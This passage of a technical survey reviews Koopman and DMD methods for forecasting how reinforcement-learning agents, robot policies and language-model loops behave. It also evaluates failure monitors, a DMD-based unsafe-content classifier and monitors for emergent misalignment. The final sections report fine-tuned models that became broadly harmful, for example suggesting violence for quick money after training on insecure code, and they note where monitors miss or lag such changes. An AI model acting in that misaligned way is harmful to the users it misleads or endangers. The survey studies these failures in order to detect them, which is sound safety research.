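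Redman formed this hypothesis before seeing the outcome, so its success is better evidence than a pattern found afterwards. But the hypothesis did not specify when the reward would rise or by how much. It also concerned the average of 25 agents, so it did not identify which agents would improve. Anyone who assumed that more training helps would also have been right. The experiment had no group of agents whose measures improved while their reward stayed flat, so it gives no false-positive rate.

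A statistic that is easier to compute might have shown the improvement just as early. If 40 of 100 trials lengthen from 50 steps to 150 and the rest stay at 50, the median is still 50 but the mean rises to 90. Redman did not compare the Koopman measures with the mean reward, the best trials or the randomness of the agents' choices.

A test could fix a rule in advance, apply it to each agent at, say, epoch 800, and predict whether that agent's reward will pass a set level by epoch 1,600. All the agents would need the same training settings, and some would have to fail to improve. If the rule never wrongly predicted improvement among 59 agents that failed to improve, its false-positive rate would be below 5% with 95% confidence. A safety warning would also have to predict a decline in performance, whereas Redman tested only a rise.

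### High rewards and chaotic motion

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that many agents that perform well are chaotic. This conflicts with Redman's assumption that a list of separate eigenvalues can describe these systems, which rests on the expectation that such agents should not be chaotic. Young and Pugeault trained three agents with each of three algorithms on seven simulated tasks with continuous actions. They shifted the starting state by 0.0001 and measured the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which the gap between two nearly identical trajectories grows.

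In the four hardest tasks, which involve a simulated walker or cheetah, all three algorithms produced agents that received high rewards and moved chaotically. Trajectories that started almost identically moved apart exponentially but stayed within a limited region. In one walking task, changing the starting angle of the torso by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different movements after 50 steps. In the three simpler tasks, two of the algorithms produced stable motion and the third produced mild chaos.

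A finite linear model cannot reproduce this behaviour. An eigenvalue above 1 implies growth without limit, and if all the eigenvalues are below 1, every disturbance dies out. The assumption that instability signals failure may hold for Redman's simpler tasks, but in the harder ones agents can be unstable and still perform well, so instability is a poor sign of failure.

The Lyapunov exponent is also an obvious comparison for any Koopman measure of stability, because measuring it requires only a simulator that can restart from a slightly different state. Small disturbances near a resting point can similarly reveal the closed loop's linearization, as in work by Jain described in *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots* (2026).

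### Looking for the environment inside a robot model

A robot that sees through a camera has no ready-made list of states. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) look for the relevant information inside OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter network that takes an image and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. They treat the arm and its surroundings under a fixed policy as a closed loop e′ = F(e), where e is the embedding, the list of numbers into which the network first converts the image.

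The OpenVLA study uses the activations in a middle layer as the dictionary for extended DMD. It also gives a theorem that the fit would predict any observable of the loop if the data and the dictionary both grew without limit. The theorem motivates the experiment but has little bearing on OpenVLA itself, because it assumes that a single endless run eventually represents all of the system's behaviour, whereas a robot episode ends when the task does.

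In their experiment, Molinari and colleagues fitted ordinary linear regressions instead of a Koopman operator. The regressions used the activations at one moment to predict how much the embedding would change over the next K steps. The data were 66,931 steps from 400 episodes of simulated tasks. On held-out data, the best regressions explained 9% to 18% of the variance when K was 1, 33% to 55% when K was 10, and 52% to 67% when K was 30.

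These figures can rise with the forecast horizon even if the distant future is no easier to predict. The change is the future embedding minus the present one, so guessing that an unusual embedding will return towards the average partly predicts it. If the present and future embeddings have equal variance and correlation ρ, this guess alone explains (1 − ρ)/2 of the variance in the change. That is 5% at ρ = 0.9 and 50% at ρ = 0, so the figure rises as the correlation falls over longer horizons.

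Molinari and colleagues ran a fairer test of whether the activations add anything to the present embedding. Regressions that used the activations did better than those using the embedding alone at every horizon in all four groups of tasks, but in 12 of the 16 cases the best regression used both, so it also had more inputs. They reported no eigenvalues and did not try to predict which episodes would fail.

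*Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) is closer to Redman's method. It applies DMD with control to an agent's internal memory, with observations, past actions and past rewards as inputs, and compares agents by their controllability matrices.

### Koopman models used to train agents

Other researchers use Koopman models to build agents rather than to study finished ones. Rozwood and colleagues use the Koopman operator to predict the value function, the total reward an agent can expect from a given state. Their agents matched or beat standard methods in four simulated environments. *Koopman Q-learning* (Weissenbacher, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) uses a Koopman model to find symmetries in recorded data and generate extra training examples from them. *KoopmanFlow* (2026) builds Koopman structure into a robot's policy.

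An agent's success in such work does not show that the fitted eigenvalues are accurate. Rozwood and colleagues warn that extended DMD often produces spurious eigenvalues. They suspect that early Koopman controllers worked well mainly because the control method keeps correcting itself from new measurements and so tolerates a poor model. In *Koopman Dreamer* (2026), an agent learns from simulated experience generated by a model with bounded eigenvalues. The bound keeps long simulations stable, but the eigenvalues then can't reveal an instability that exceeds it.

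### Predicting failures in robots

Most of the recent failure monitors for robots use other signals. Sentinel, described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks whether a robot's successive plans are consistent and uses a vision-language model to assess whether the task is progressing. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) trains a small monitor on the robot model's activations. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts the consequences of a proposed action before the robot carries it out.

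The usual tests of such monitors can reward an alarm for simply waiting. Successful trials end when the robot completes the task, while failed ones continue until a time limit, so an alarm that goes off late enough will catch mostly failures. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared an existing monitor, FIPER, with a clock that uses no sensor data. They scored both on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks, and on one of them it scored 0.971 against 0.712. In a separate experiment with 816 new episodes, changing only the rule for ending a trial raised the clock's score from 0.500 to 0.965. The clock never did significantly better on a measure that rewards early alarms.

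Trial length would distort a test of Koopman eigenvalues in the same way. In CartPole the effect is reversed, because the reward is the number of steps the pole stays up, so good trials last longer. A fair comparison uses only trials still running at a given step and only the data available up to that step.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with two other robot models. All the failures in its simulations ran to the 220-step limit, so episode length alone identified them with an AUROC of 1.000. One monitor measured how long the robot's hand had barely moved, and its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when limited to the early part of each episode.

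They also calculated whether acting on the alarms would save more than it lost, measuring both in resets and counting a typical successful attempt as a tenth of a reset. For one robot model, 13.7% of attempts failed. The monitor caught 88% of these failures, at step 133 on average, and stopping each one early saved 87 steps, or about 0.09 resets. A false alarm lost about 1.24 resets, because it interrupted an attempt that would have succeeded. Acting on the alarms was therefore worthwhile only if they interrupted at most 1.0% of successful attempts, but they interrupted 7.25%. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would need a false-positive rate no higher than 2.8% to 3.3% to break even.

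The alarms also often came too late to save the attempt. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted failed episodes from many saved moments to see when the robot could still succeed. If the robot continued as before, only 14 of 66 failures contained a moment with at least an even chance of success, and the last such moment typically came at step 44. A scripted recovery, in which the robot paused, released its grip if necessary and backed away before trying again, raised the count from 14 to 33.

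## Language models in conversations and repeated calls

A language-model agent also works in a closed loop. The model writes text, the software around it carries out any commands in that text, and the results go into the model's next input. Before fitting a Koopman model to this loop, a researcher must define its state and what counts as one time step. Kim and colleagues treated the move from one transformer layer to the next as a step. In a conversation, a step can be one token or one complete call to the model.

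### What the state includes

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, separates the text that the model receives, X, from the model and from the update rule that builds the next input. The model draws an output Y at random, with probabilities that depend on X and a fixed instruction. The update rule N then gives

X′ = N(X, Y).

An append rule adds Y to the end of X, a replace rule keeps only Y, and a dialog rule adds Y with a speaker's name. In these simple loops, X is the state because only X and random sampling affect what happens next.

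The visible conversation is usually only part of X, which can also contain a system prompt hidden from the user or notes saved from earlier sessions. If the agent has tools, the state includes everything the tools can read or change, such as files, databases and web pages. Two agents with identical contexts can behave differently after the next command if their files differ.

Researchers often convert the text into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers meant to capture its meaning. An embedding is an observable and doesn't generally determine the next step. Suppose a coding agent gets a 1,000-word test log in each of two runs, and the logs are identical except that one ends with "0 failed" and the other with "1 failed". The agent publishes the code in the first run and looks for a bug in the second. If the embedding is a simple average of one vector of length 1 per word, the embeddings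 of the two logs are at most 0.002 apart. If the embeddings of the two next steps are 1 apart, a matrix would have to stretch the difference at least 500-fold to predict both. A least-squares fit would probably treat such a small difference as noise.

Modern embedding models do more than take averages, but they still compress long texts. In Kaplanski's main analysis, two different states can have identical embeddings, because the model receives up to 12,000 characters while the embedding covers only the last 4,000. An instruction in the first 8,000 can therefore change the output without changing the embedding. *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026) likewise treats embeddings as only an indirect estimate of the internal states that determine a model's output.

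Delay embedding helps only if the missing information has left a trace in recent measurements. If a user told the agent forty steps ago to delete a folder as soon as a certain name appears, the agent's outputs since then may contain no sign of that instruction. Adding an observable for the instruction would solve the problem, but the analyst would have to know that the instruction existed.

For a loop whose context has a maximum length, the exact Koopman operator is a finite matrix, but one too large to compute in practice. It has a row for every possible context, listing the probability of each possible next context. Each row adds up to 1, so no eigenvalue can be larger than 1 in size. An eigenvalue above 1 in a fitted model can only reflect temporary growth or a fitting error. Eigenvalues just below 1 usually mean that the loop rarely moves from one pattern of behaviour to another.

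### Fifty rewrites and fifty negations

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, ran two loops with a replace rule and no tools, both starting from the same sentence about music connecting people. With one prompt, the model had to make the sentence slightly more fluent while keeping its exact meaning. With the other, it had to summarize the text in one sentence and then negate the main idea in an abstract way. The model was an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Tacheny reports one run of 50 steps for each prompt.

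Tacheny measured similarity between embeddings on a scale adjusted to match human judgements, where 1 is the closest in meaning. A cluster is a stretch of the run in which successive sentences stay similar and none is too far from the cluster's centre.

| | Repeated rewriting | Repeated negation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous sentence | 0.82 to 0.95 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the first sentence | Settles near 0.75 | Mostly below 0.2 |
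| Clusters, with a narrow, medium and wide limit | 5, 2 and 1 | None |

Tacheny concludes that a loop that repeatedly rewrites a sentence settles, while one that repeatedly negates it wanders. The first result is close to what the model was prompted to do, and fifty independent rewrites of the original sentence might look just as settled. The second may depend on the definition of a cluster, which requires a similarity of at least 0.8 between successive sentences. A loop that alternated forever between two opposite sentences would also have no clusters, so it could be mistaken for one that wanders. Comparing each sentence with the one two steps earlier would distinguish the two.

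Kaplanski does check for returns after two steps, and labels similar loops quite differently. Repeated paraphrasing counts as oscillating, and repeated summarizing and negating as a collapse into a narrow range of texts. The two studies used different models, prompts and criteria, so a label from one setup may not apply to another. Neither fitted a Koopman operator or forecast later steps of a loop.

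### How much text it takes to move a loop

Kaplanski ran 37 experiments on GPT-4o mini and repeated some of the work on the smaller GPT-4.1 nano. The largest experiment followed 1,350 undisturbed loops for 40 steps under each of three combinations of instruction and update rule. To test how easily a loop can be moved, Kaplanski inserted text at a fixed step of a 30-step run and compared the final cluster with that of an undisturbed run from the same start. The most effective insertions came from late steps of other runs of the same loop, so they read like natural continuations.

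In the main append loop, even two undisturbed runs from the same starting text ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. If the most likely final cluster has probability p, two independent runs end in the same cluster with probability at least p². This happened about 65% of the time, so on average p can't exceed √0.65, or about 0.81. So no method that forecasts from the starting text alone could name the right cluster in more than about 81% of runs.

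With about 40 inserted tokens, half of the loops ended in a different cluster from their undisturbed partners. The share levelled off near 67%, which is 32 percentage points above the level that chance differences produce. Off-topic text had no clear effect in this loop.

How often inserted text had a lasting effect depended on how much history the loop kept. When the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens immediately moved 36% of runs out of their cluster, and those runs were also outside it at the end. About 16% were still in the cluster they had jumped to. When the loop kept its full history, the share that left their cluster and ended outside it reached 50% at about 400 tokens and 75% to 80% at 1,500. The model was the same in both cases, so testing it with one memory rule does not show how it will behave with another.

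The results also depended on how long the test ran. After a 1,500-token insertion, 51% of runs with full history were still in the cluster they had jumped to, compared with 32% after a 2,000-token insertion. When Kaplanski continued the runs for another 50 steps, the figures were 53% and 46%, so most of the apparent drop disappeared.

Nearly all replace loops switched, mostly because the update rule made the inserted text the entire next state. When the model saw the inserted text for one step and its own output became the next state, only 12% to 32% switched. A Koopman model of such a loop would have to treat inserted text as an input, as DMD with control does. It would apply only to the update rule used in the data.

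### One matrix from prompts to responses

Chowdhury, Chen and Edelman (2026), in *Using Composition Operators to Linearize LLM Semantic Transformations*, study a single call. Let L be the function that turns a prompt x into a response, and let f be any number computed from a response, such as its length. The composition operator C turns f into a number computed from the prompt:

(Cf)(x) = f(L(x)).

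This is the Koopman operator's definition, except that prompts and responses can belong to different spaces. C is linear for the same reason.

To approximate it, they compute embedding features for n prompts and their responses. The prompt features form the rows of a matrix X and the response features the rows of Y. The matrix K = X⁺Y then predicts response features from prompt features with the smallest total squared error. This is the DMD formula with rows and columns exchanged, and K doesn't have to be square.

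The exact operator preserves lengths if we define the length of an observable as the square root of its average squared value. For example, let f be 1 for a refusal and 0 for any other response, and suppose the model refuses 30% of the prompts. The average of f² over the responses and the average of (Cf)² over the prompts are both 0.3, because they are averages of the same numbers. This holds for every deterministic function L, even one that assigns responses arbitrarily, so it is not evidence about what a model has learned.

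It does imply that all singular values of the exact operator are 1. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along its main directions. With suitably scaled features, the fitted matrix has smaller singular values to the extent that the prompt features can't linearly predict the response features. Chowdhury and colleagues measured this for three tasks with 220 prompts each, using responses from humans and four language models with 0.36 to 1.1 billion parameters. The researchers used two embedding models, BGE-base and MiniLM, and kept 25 features for the prompts and 25 for the responses.

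| Prompt and response pairs | Mean singular value, BGE-base | Mean singular value, MiniLM |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 0.783 | 0.782 |
| Brainstorming | 0.710 | 0.707 |
| Creative writing | 0.686 | 0.706 |
| Random pairs | 0.317 | 0.317 |

After rescaling, the BGE-base fit explained on average 68% of the variance in the response features for summarization and 53% for creative writing. Random pairs gave 13%, about what one expects from fitting 25 features to 200 examples at a time, so the fits capture a real relationship. Part of that relationship may simply be that a summarization prompt usually contains the text to summarize, so the response shares its topic and many of its words.

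Within each task, the singular values were similar for all five responders. They seem to depend more on the task and the embedding than on who answered, so they are unpromising as a sign that a model's behaviour has changed.

Chowdhury and colleagues leave randomness and chains of agents to future work. With randomness, the operator uses expected values, which can only shorten an observable. If f is 1 or −1 with equal probability whatever the prompt, its expected value is always 0, which leaves nothing to predict. For a chain of agents, one would multiply the agents' matrices. Chowdhury and colleagues hope to predict the product's singular values from those of each matrix, but this also requires an assumption about how the matrices line up. For example, if two matrices each preserve one of two directions and erase the other, their product is zero only if they preserve different directions.

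### Classifying safe and unsafe exchanges

Other researchers treat each token as a time step. Kayal and Dashti mention a 2019 method that applied DMD to word sequences to build sentence embeddings, and *DMDIntel* (2026) applies DMD to a model's hidden states to explain how the model classifies texts. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026), by Wilson and Akrout, uses fitted operators to detect hallucinations. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026), by Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson, extends that detector to unsafe content.

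Their method uses a separate embedding model to turn each token into a vector and adds further functions of that vector, as in extended DMD. It then fits four matrices, for safe prompts, unsafe prompts, safe responses and unsafe responses. Each predicts the next token's vector from the current one. For a new exchange, let P_u and R_u be the total squared errors of the two unsafe matrices on the prompt and the response, and P_s and R_s those of the safe matrices. The score is

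√(R_u + P_u) − √(R_s + P_s).

If the unsafe matrices have a total squared error of 81 and the safe ones 100, the score is 9 − 10 = −1. The method labels an exchange unsafe if its score is below a threshold.

Akrout and colleagues tested three embedding models on three datasets. The table shows the best F1 score in each case and the accuracy of the same classifier. F1 combines the share of unsafe exchanges caught and the share of alarms that are correct. It is high only when both shares are high.

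| Dataset | Test exchanges | F1, all responses | Accuracy, all responses | F1, responses of 150 tokens or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 12,000 | 73.8% | 80.3% | 77.0% |
| BeaverTails | 12,000 | 80.0% | 78.4% | 86.7% |
| Synthetic refusals with reasoning | 710 | 83.7% | 89.7% | 80.0% |

Language models fine-tuned as safety classifiers did better than Akrout and colleagues' method. The paper cites an F1 of up to 87.3% on BeaverTails and 86.8% on Aegis for these models, though elsewhere it gives 80.8% for the Aegis classifier. Akrout and colleagues describe their method as needing no task-specific training, but fitting its four matrices requires labelled safe and unsafe examples. They did not try a simple linear classifier on the average token vector, which would show whether token order matters. The unsafe matrix might do better on unsafe texts merely because it was fitted to texts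 with similar words.

They suggest that the classifier's BeaverTails scores rise with response length because longer responses provide richer dynamics. A more likely reason is that unsafe responses are more common among the long ones. The published scores imply that about 55% of all responses are unsafe, compared with about 67% of those with at least 150 tokens. Labelling every response unsafe would therefore give an F1 of about 71% on all responses and 80% on the longer ones, a bigger rise than the classifier's.

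The Aegis scores imply that the classifier caught 73% of unsafe exchanges and flagged about 15% of safe ones. Unsafe exchanges are much rarer in most real uses. If 1% of exchanges were unsafe, only about one in twenty flagged exchanges would be unsafe.

Akrout and colleagues added prompts to catch exchanges in which each side looks harmless on its own. In their example, a customer asks about a missing parcel and the model grants a refund it shouldn't. But the score contains no term that links the prompt to the response. If the safe matrices have the smaller error on both the prompt and the response, they also have the smaller total, so with a threshold of zero the method classifies the exchange as safe. It could catch such a case only if the response's token vectors already reflected the prompt. Adding prompts changed the F1 for all Aegis responses only slightly, from 72.1% to 73.8% with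 Llama-3 and from 72.9% to 71.9% with Qwen3-Embed.

The classifier labels completed responses, so the 150 tokens in the table are the minimum length of a whole response. One could compute the score after each token, but Akrout and colleagues did not measure how soon it would become reliable. A related paper by Akrout and Wilson, *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation* (2026), examines in theory when accumulated errors can distinguish two fitted operators.

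Scoring BeaverTails prompts alone, before the model had written anything, came closest to giving an advance warning. With Qwen3-Embed, this caught 69% of the unsafe cases at an implied false-positive rate of about 26%. It works like an ordinary prompt filter and does not forecast how a conversation will develop.

### Using eigenvalues to encourage exploration

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can make a language model too predictable, so that it stops trying new ways to solve problems. The usual measure of this is entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible. *ReLaX* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Koopman eigenvalues of the model's hidden states.

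For each response, the method passes the last layer's hidden state at every token through a learned dictionary and fits a matrix that maps each token's output to the next token's. It then calculates the variance of the magnitudes of the matrix's eigenvalues. An added term in the training objective rewards a larger variance, but only in responses that scored above the average for their problem. A penalty limits changes to the model when the variance gets too high.

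A Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters averaged 50.8% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with this method, compared with 40.6% for the standard method, GRPO, and 45.8% for the best earlier alternative with a full set of scores. Zhang and colleagues print lower averages, such as 43.5% for their method and 34.8% for GRPO, which equal the sum of the six scores divided by seven.

These results do not show that the eigenvalues can predict a problem in training. Under GRPO alone, their variance and the entropy both dropped within the first 50 steps, and Zhang and colleagues do not report that the variance dropped first. A larger variance is not always better. A method that raised entropy directly also raised the variance but made the model worse, and training collapsed when the new term applied to poor responses as well. The variance also ignores the eigenvalues' angles, so it is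 0 for eigenvalues of 1, −1 and i, although they describe a constant, an alternation and a four-step cycle.

### Deadlines for simulated debates

Khan and Dey (2026) do make forecasts, for several agents that exchange opinions until they agree. In *Certifying Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems via Koopman Spectral Analysis*, they aim to predict how many rounds a debate between language models will take. They tested the method only on a simulation without language models, and name real debates as future work. Each simulated agent's opinion is a list of numbers. In every round, the agent moves its opinion part of the way towards a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' opinions, with more weight on those similar to its own.

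They fit extended DMD to earlier debates and find the slowest-decaying pattern of disagreement. If its eigenvalue has size λ, disagreement should fall to 5% of its initial level within

T = ln(20) / (−ln λ)

rounds. In one experiment, 15 debates gave λ = 0.881, and hence a deadline of 24 rounds. In 60 new debates the majority answer was always stable from then on, and disagreement reached 5% after 12.7 rounds on average.

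Khan and Dey also compared four forecasts in 24 configurations of 8 to 32 agents:

| Method | Median forecast divided by actual number of rounds | Deadline long enough |
|---|---|---|
| Koopman eigenvalue | 1.92 | 100% |
| Exponential curve fitted to the disagreement | 0.89 | 42% |
| Theory for fixed influence between agents | 0.84 | 50% |
| Always five rounds | 0.23 | 4% |

The Koopman deadline was safe because it was usually about twice as long as necessary. The simple curve forecast the actual number of rounds better, with a median error of 31% compared with 92%. A fair test of the deadlines would give the curve a similar safety margin. The Koopman method followed differences between configurations more closely, with a correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.87 on logarithmic scales. In a separate test, plain DMD did as well as extended DMD.

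The method was least reliable when the agents never agreed, which is when a warning would be most useful. In one setting, no debate reached agreement within 200 rounds, but the estimated eigenvalue was 0.983, which implies a deadline of 175 rounds. Khan and Dey recognize that such a deadline can't be trusted and now withhold it when the eigenvalue is this close to 1. Agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The majority was right in only 67% of the simulated debates.

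*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) applies a similar stability condition to the spread of false claims between agents. Its matrix comes from a model the researchers specified, so it isn't a Koopman fit either.

### Forecasting agents that use tools

No one appears to have published a Koopman forecast of a tool-using language-model agent over many steps. Other methods already predict whether such agents will fail, and a Koopman model would have to improve on them.

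In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) represent an agent's actions and observations as a path through an embedding space. Simple classifiers, trained separately for each task, predicted the outcome of new runs with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Comparing runs of the same task matters because a predictor could otherwise succeed just by recognizing hard tasks. The researchers also trained a model that works on new tasks from a few examples and makes confident predictions long before a run ends. Using it to stop runs early cut the computation for reinforcement learning by up to 47.3%, with about the same final performance.

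*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) maps the steps that agents take and which steps follow which. Features from this map predicted failure with an AUROC of up to 0.94, and a version that used only the first part of a run could rank failing coding runs above successful ones by risk of failure. A map built from the runs of four language models could reproduce the step sequences of each, which suggests that the surrounding software shapes the sequences more than the model does. A Koopman model fitted to such steps could also describe mainly the software.

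The earliest warnings of failure come from the model's hidden states. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), linear classifiers on these states predicted failure from the first round of interaction, and adding observable behaviour did not improve the predictions. The classifiers needed only one fixed measurement, so a Koopman model would have to improve on them by using how hidden states change over time.

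Early signals are not always available without access to hidden states. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested measures of a model's uncertainty throughout long research tasks and found them little use for early prediction. In successful runs, confidence at the final step was 15 percentage points above the average for the first 70% of the run, and in failed runs it was 6 points below. Because the difference was clearest only once the agent had finished, the paper recommends using confidence to decide whether to retry a completed task, not whether to interrupt one in progress.

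## Sudden changes of behaviour during fine-tuning

The monitors for tool-using agents predict whether an agent will complete its task, but before deployment, developers would most need a warning when training makes a model harmful in situations the training data did not cover. The best-studied example begins with fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a small, specialized dataset. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

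*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a rise in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the subject of the training data and that does not come from a loss of ability. This excludes a model trained on bad medical advice that only gives more bad medical advice, and a model that has become incoherent.

### Why narrow training spreads

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) looks for the cause inside GPT-4o and finds a pattern of activations that is strongest when the model reads quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. The paper suggests that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that strengthening a malicious one is an easy way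 to make bad code or bad advice more likely. The model would then show that character's other habits too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) adds that general misalignment reaches a lower loss than misalignment confined to the training topic.

The pattern might also give an early warning. It was already stronger when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment became noticeable at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But this experiment compared finished models trained on different mixtures, so it doesn't show that the pattern changes before behaviour does within a single run.

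### When the behaviour changes

Two studies from 2025 described the change as a phase transition. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small matrix added to them. They reduced the added matrix to rank 1 and found a sharp transition in training. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce it with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and risky financial advice. Following Turner and colleagues, they tracked the direction of the adapter's path through

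cos(v_{t−5} − v_t, v_{t+5} − v_t),

where v_t is an adapter vector at step t. The value is −1 on a straight path and +1 if the path turns back on itself.

Rao and colleagues found a spike at about step 200, but it did not match the misalignment scores. They also did not see the clear spike in gradient norm that Turner and colleagues had reported. In later phases of training the path turned repeatedly, whether the model was getting better or worse. This is evidence against a reliable signal in the weights, but it is not conclusive, because the misalignment scores Rao and colleagues cite come from runs with a larger adapter than the one that produced the spike.

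They also found that a misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good advice, and then resisted further bad training. Much of this was an artefact of the good answers being longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again.

Arnold and Lörch (2025) reported in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* that behaviour changes later than the peak in the gradient norm suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) write in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Arnold and Lörch also found that alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and deteriorated last, after style and persona.

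Schreiber and Goldstein followed 12 open models through about 40 steps of training on insecure code. At each checkpoint they scored 720 sentence completions and compared the model with one trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with over 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant change up to step 8 with either seed, and Qwen3-235B showed none up to step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Step 8 is only a fifth of the way through the run, but they describe the misalignment as late because the models had by then learned most of the coding task.

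*Emergent Misalignment* (Park, Chauhan and Liu, 2026) reports the most frequent measurements, scoring Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct every two steps. During fine-tuning on harmful medical data, malicious answers appeared at steps 14 to 16, in the first 3–4% of training. By step 20, the average malice score had reached 31 out of 100 with mildly harmful data and 47 with strongly harmful data. The paper describes the change as gradual, but it took only a few steps.

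Park and colleagues propose using invented facts as an early warning, because these increased from step 2. They estimate a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints. The first malicious answers appeared by the seventh or eighth checkpoint, so the warning can't have preceded them by that much. The signal also gives false alarms. With harmful mathematics data, the score for invented facts rose above 60 while the score for malice stayed near zero.

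### A monitor with no lead time

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of an early warning. The researchers identified directions in a model's activations for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they measured how far the average activation on 115 neutral prompts had moved along each direction. They then estimated the current misalignment rate from these seven numbers, using a regression fitted to earlier fine-tuning runs.

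The estimate was checked by sampling one answer to each of 72 questions. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if over 6% of the usable answers were misaligned. The test covered 36 new runs, with four models, three datasets and three seeds.

| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
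| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
| Overall size of the change in weights | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

The monitor detected misalignment well but rarely predicted it. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised its first alarm before the change in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four, so the median lead was zero. This is unsurprising because the regression learned to estimate the present rate, not a future one. Checkpoints were ten steps apart, so a lead of a few steps could also have gone unnoticed.

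None of the 12 runs that stayed safe triggered an alarm, but all 12 used the same dataset of number sequences. In a harder test, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on the same questions about extreme sports, with either dangerous or safe answers, and the monitor flagged only 0.9% of the safe checkpoints. But the monitor did not transfer reliably to other models. Without refitting, it missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

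Even an alarm that gives no advance warning is useful before deployment, because a developer can return to an earlier checkpoint. In Schreiber and Goldstein's coding runs, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment kept 93% of the task performance on average. A forecast would therefore have to offer a further benefit, such as saving the computing time used after the change or catching a change that the test questions miss.

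### Sudden change or a sudden metric

Most of these studies count an answer as misaligned if a language-model judge gives it an alignment score below 30 out of 100. The reported rate is then the probability that a score Z falls below the threshold τ, or P(Z < τ). This can turn a gradual change into an apparent jump. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and their average falls by exactly one point every five steps:

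| Step | Average score | Share of answers below 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0.0% |
| 100 | 70 | 0.003% |
| 200 | 50 | 2.3% |
| 250 | 40 | 15.9% |
| 300 | 30 | 50.0% |
| 350 | 20 | 84.1% |
| 400 | 10 | 97.7% |

The model changes at a constant pace, but the misalignment rate stays near zero for half the run and then rises sharply. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that steady change can look sudden in this way when larger models seem to gain new abilities. A significance test can also hide a gradual change until it is large enough to detect. With more completions per checkpoint, Schreiber and Goldstein might have detected a slow change at an earlier checkpoint.

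One check is to move the threshold. In the example, half the answers fall below 30 at step 300, but half fall below 50 at step 200. If the model had switched between two kinds of answer, both thresholds would give about the same step. Another check is to plot all the scores at each checkpoint. A gradual decline lowers the whole group of scores, whereas a switch leaves most scores high and adds a second group near zero. That second group can grow slowly or quickly, so its size also has to be plotted over time.

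These checks need a judge that gives finely graded scores. Domingues and colleagues average all the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the judge assigns to it. If the judge assigns a probability of 60% to a score of 20 and 40% to a score of 60, the result is 36. Using only the most likely score would give 20 and count the answer as misaligned.

Some jumps remain under a continuous metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared checkpoints on multiple-choice exams and found the same tipping point in accuracy, in the probability of the correct answer and in a squared-error score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that networks trained with different seeds still fell into separate clusters under a continuous score. Both studies concern abilities, so they don't establish whether jumps in misalignment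 also remain.

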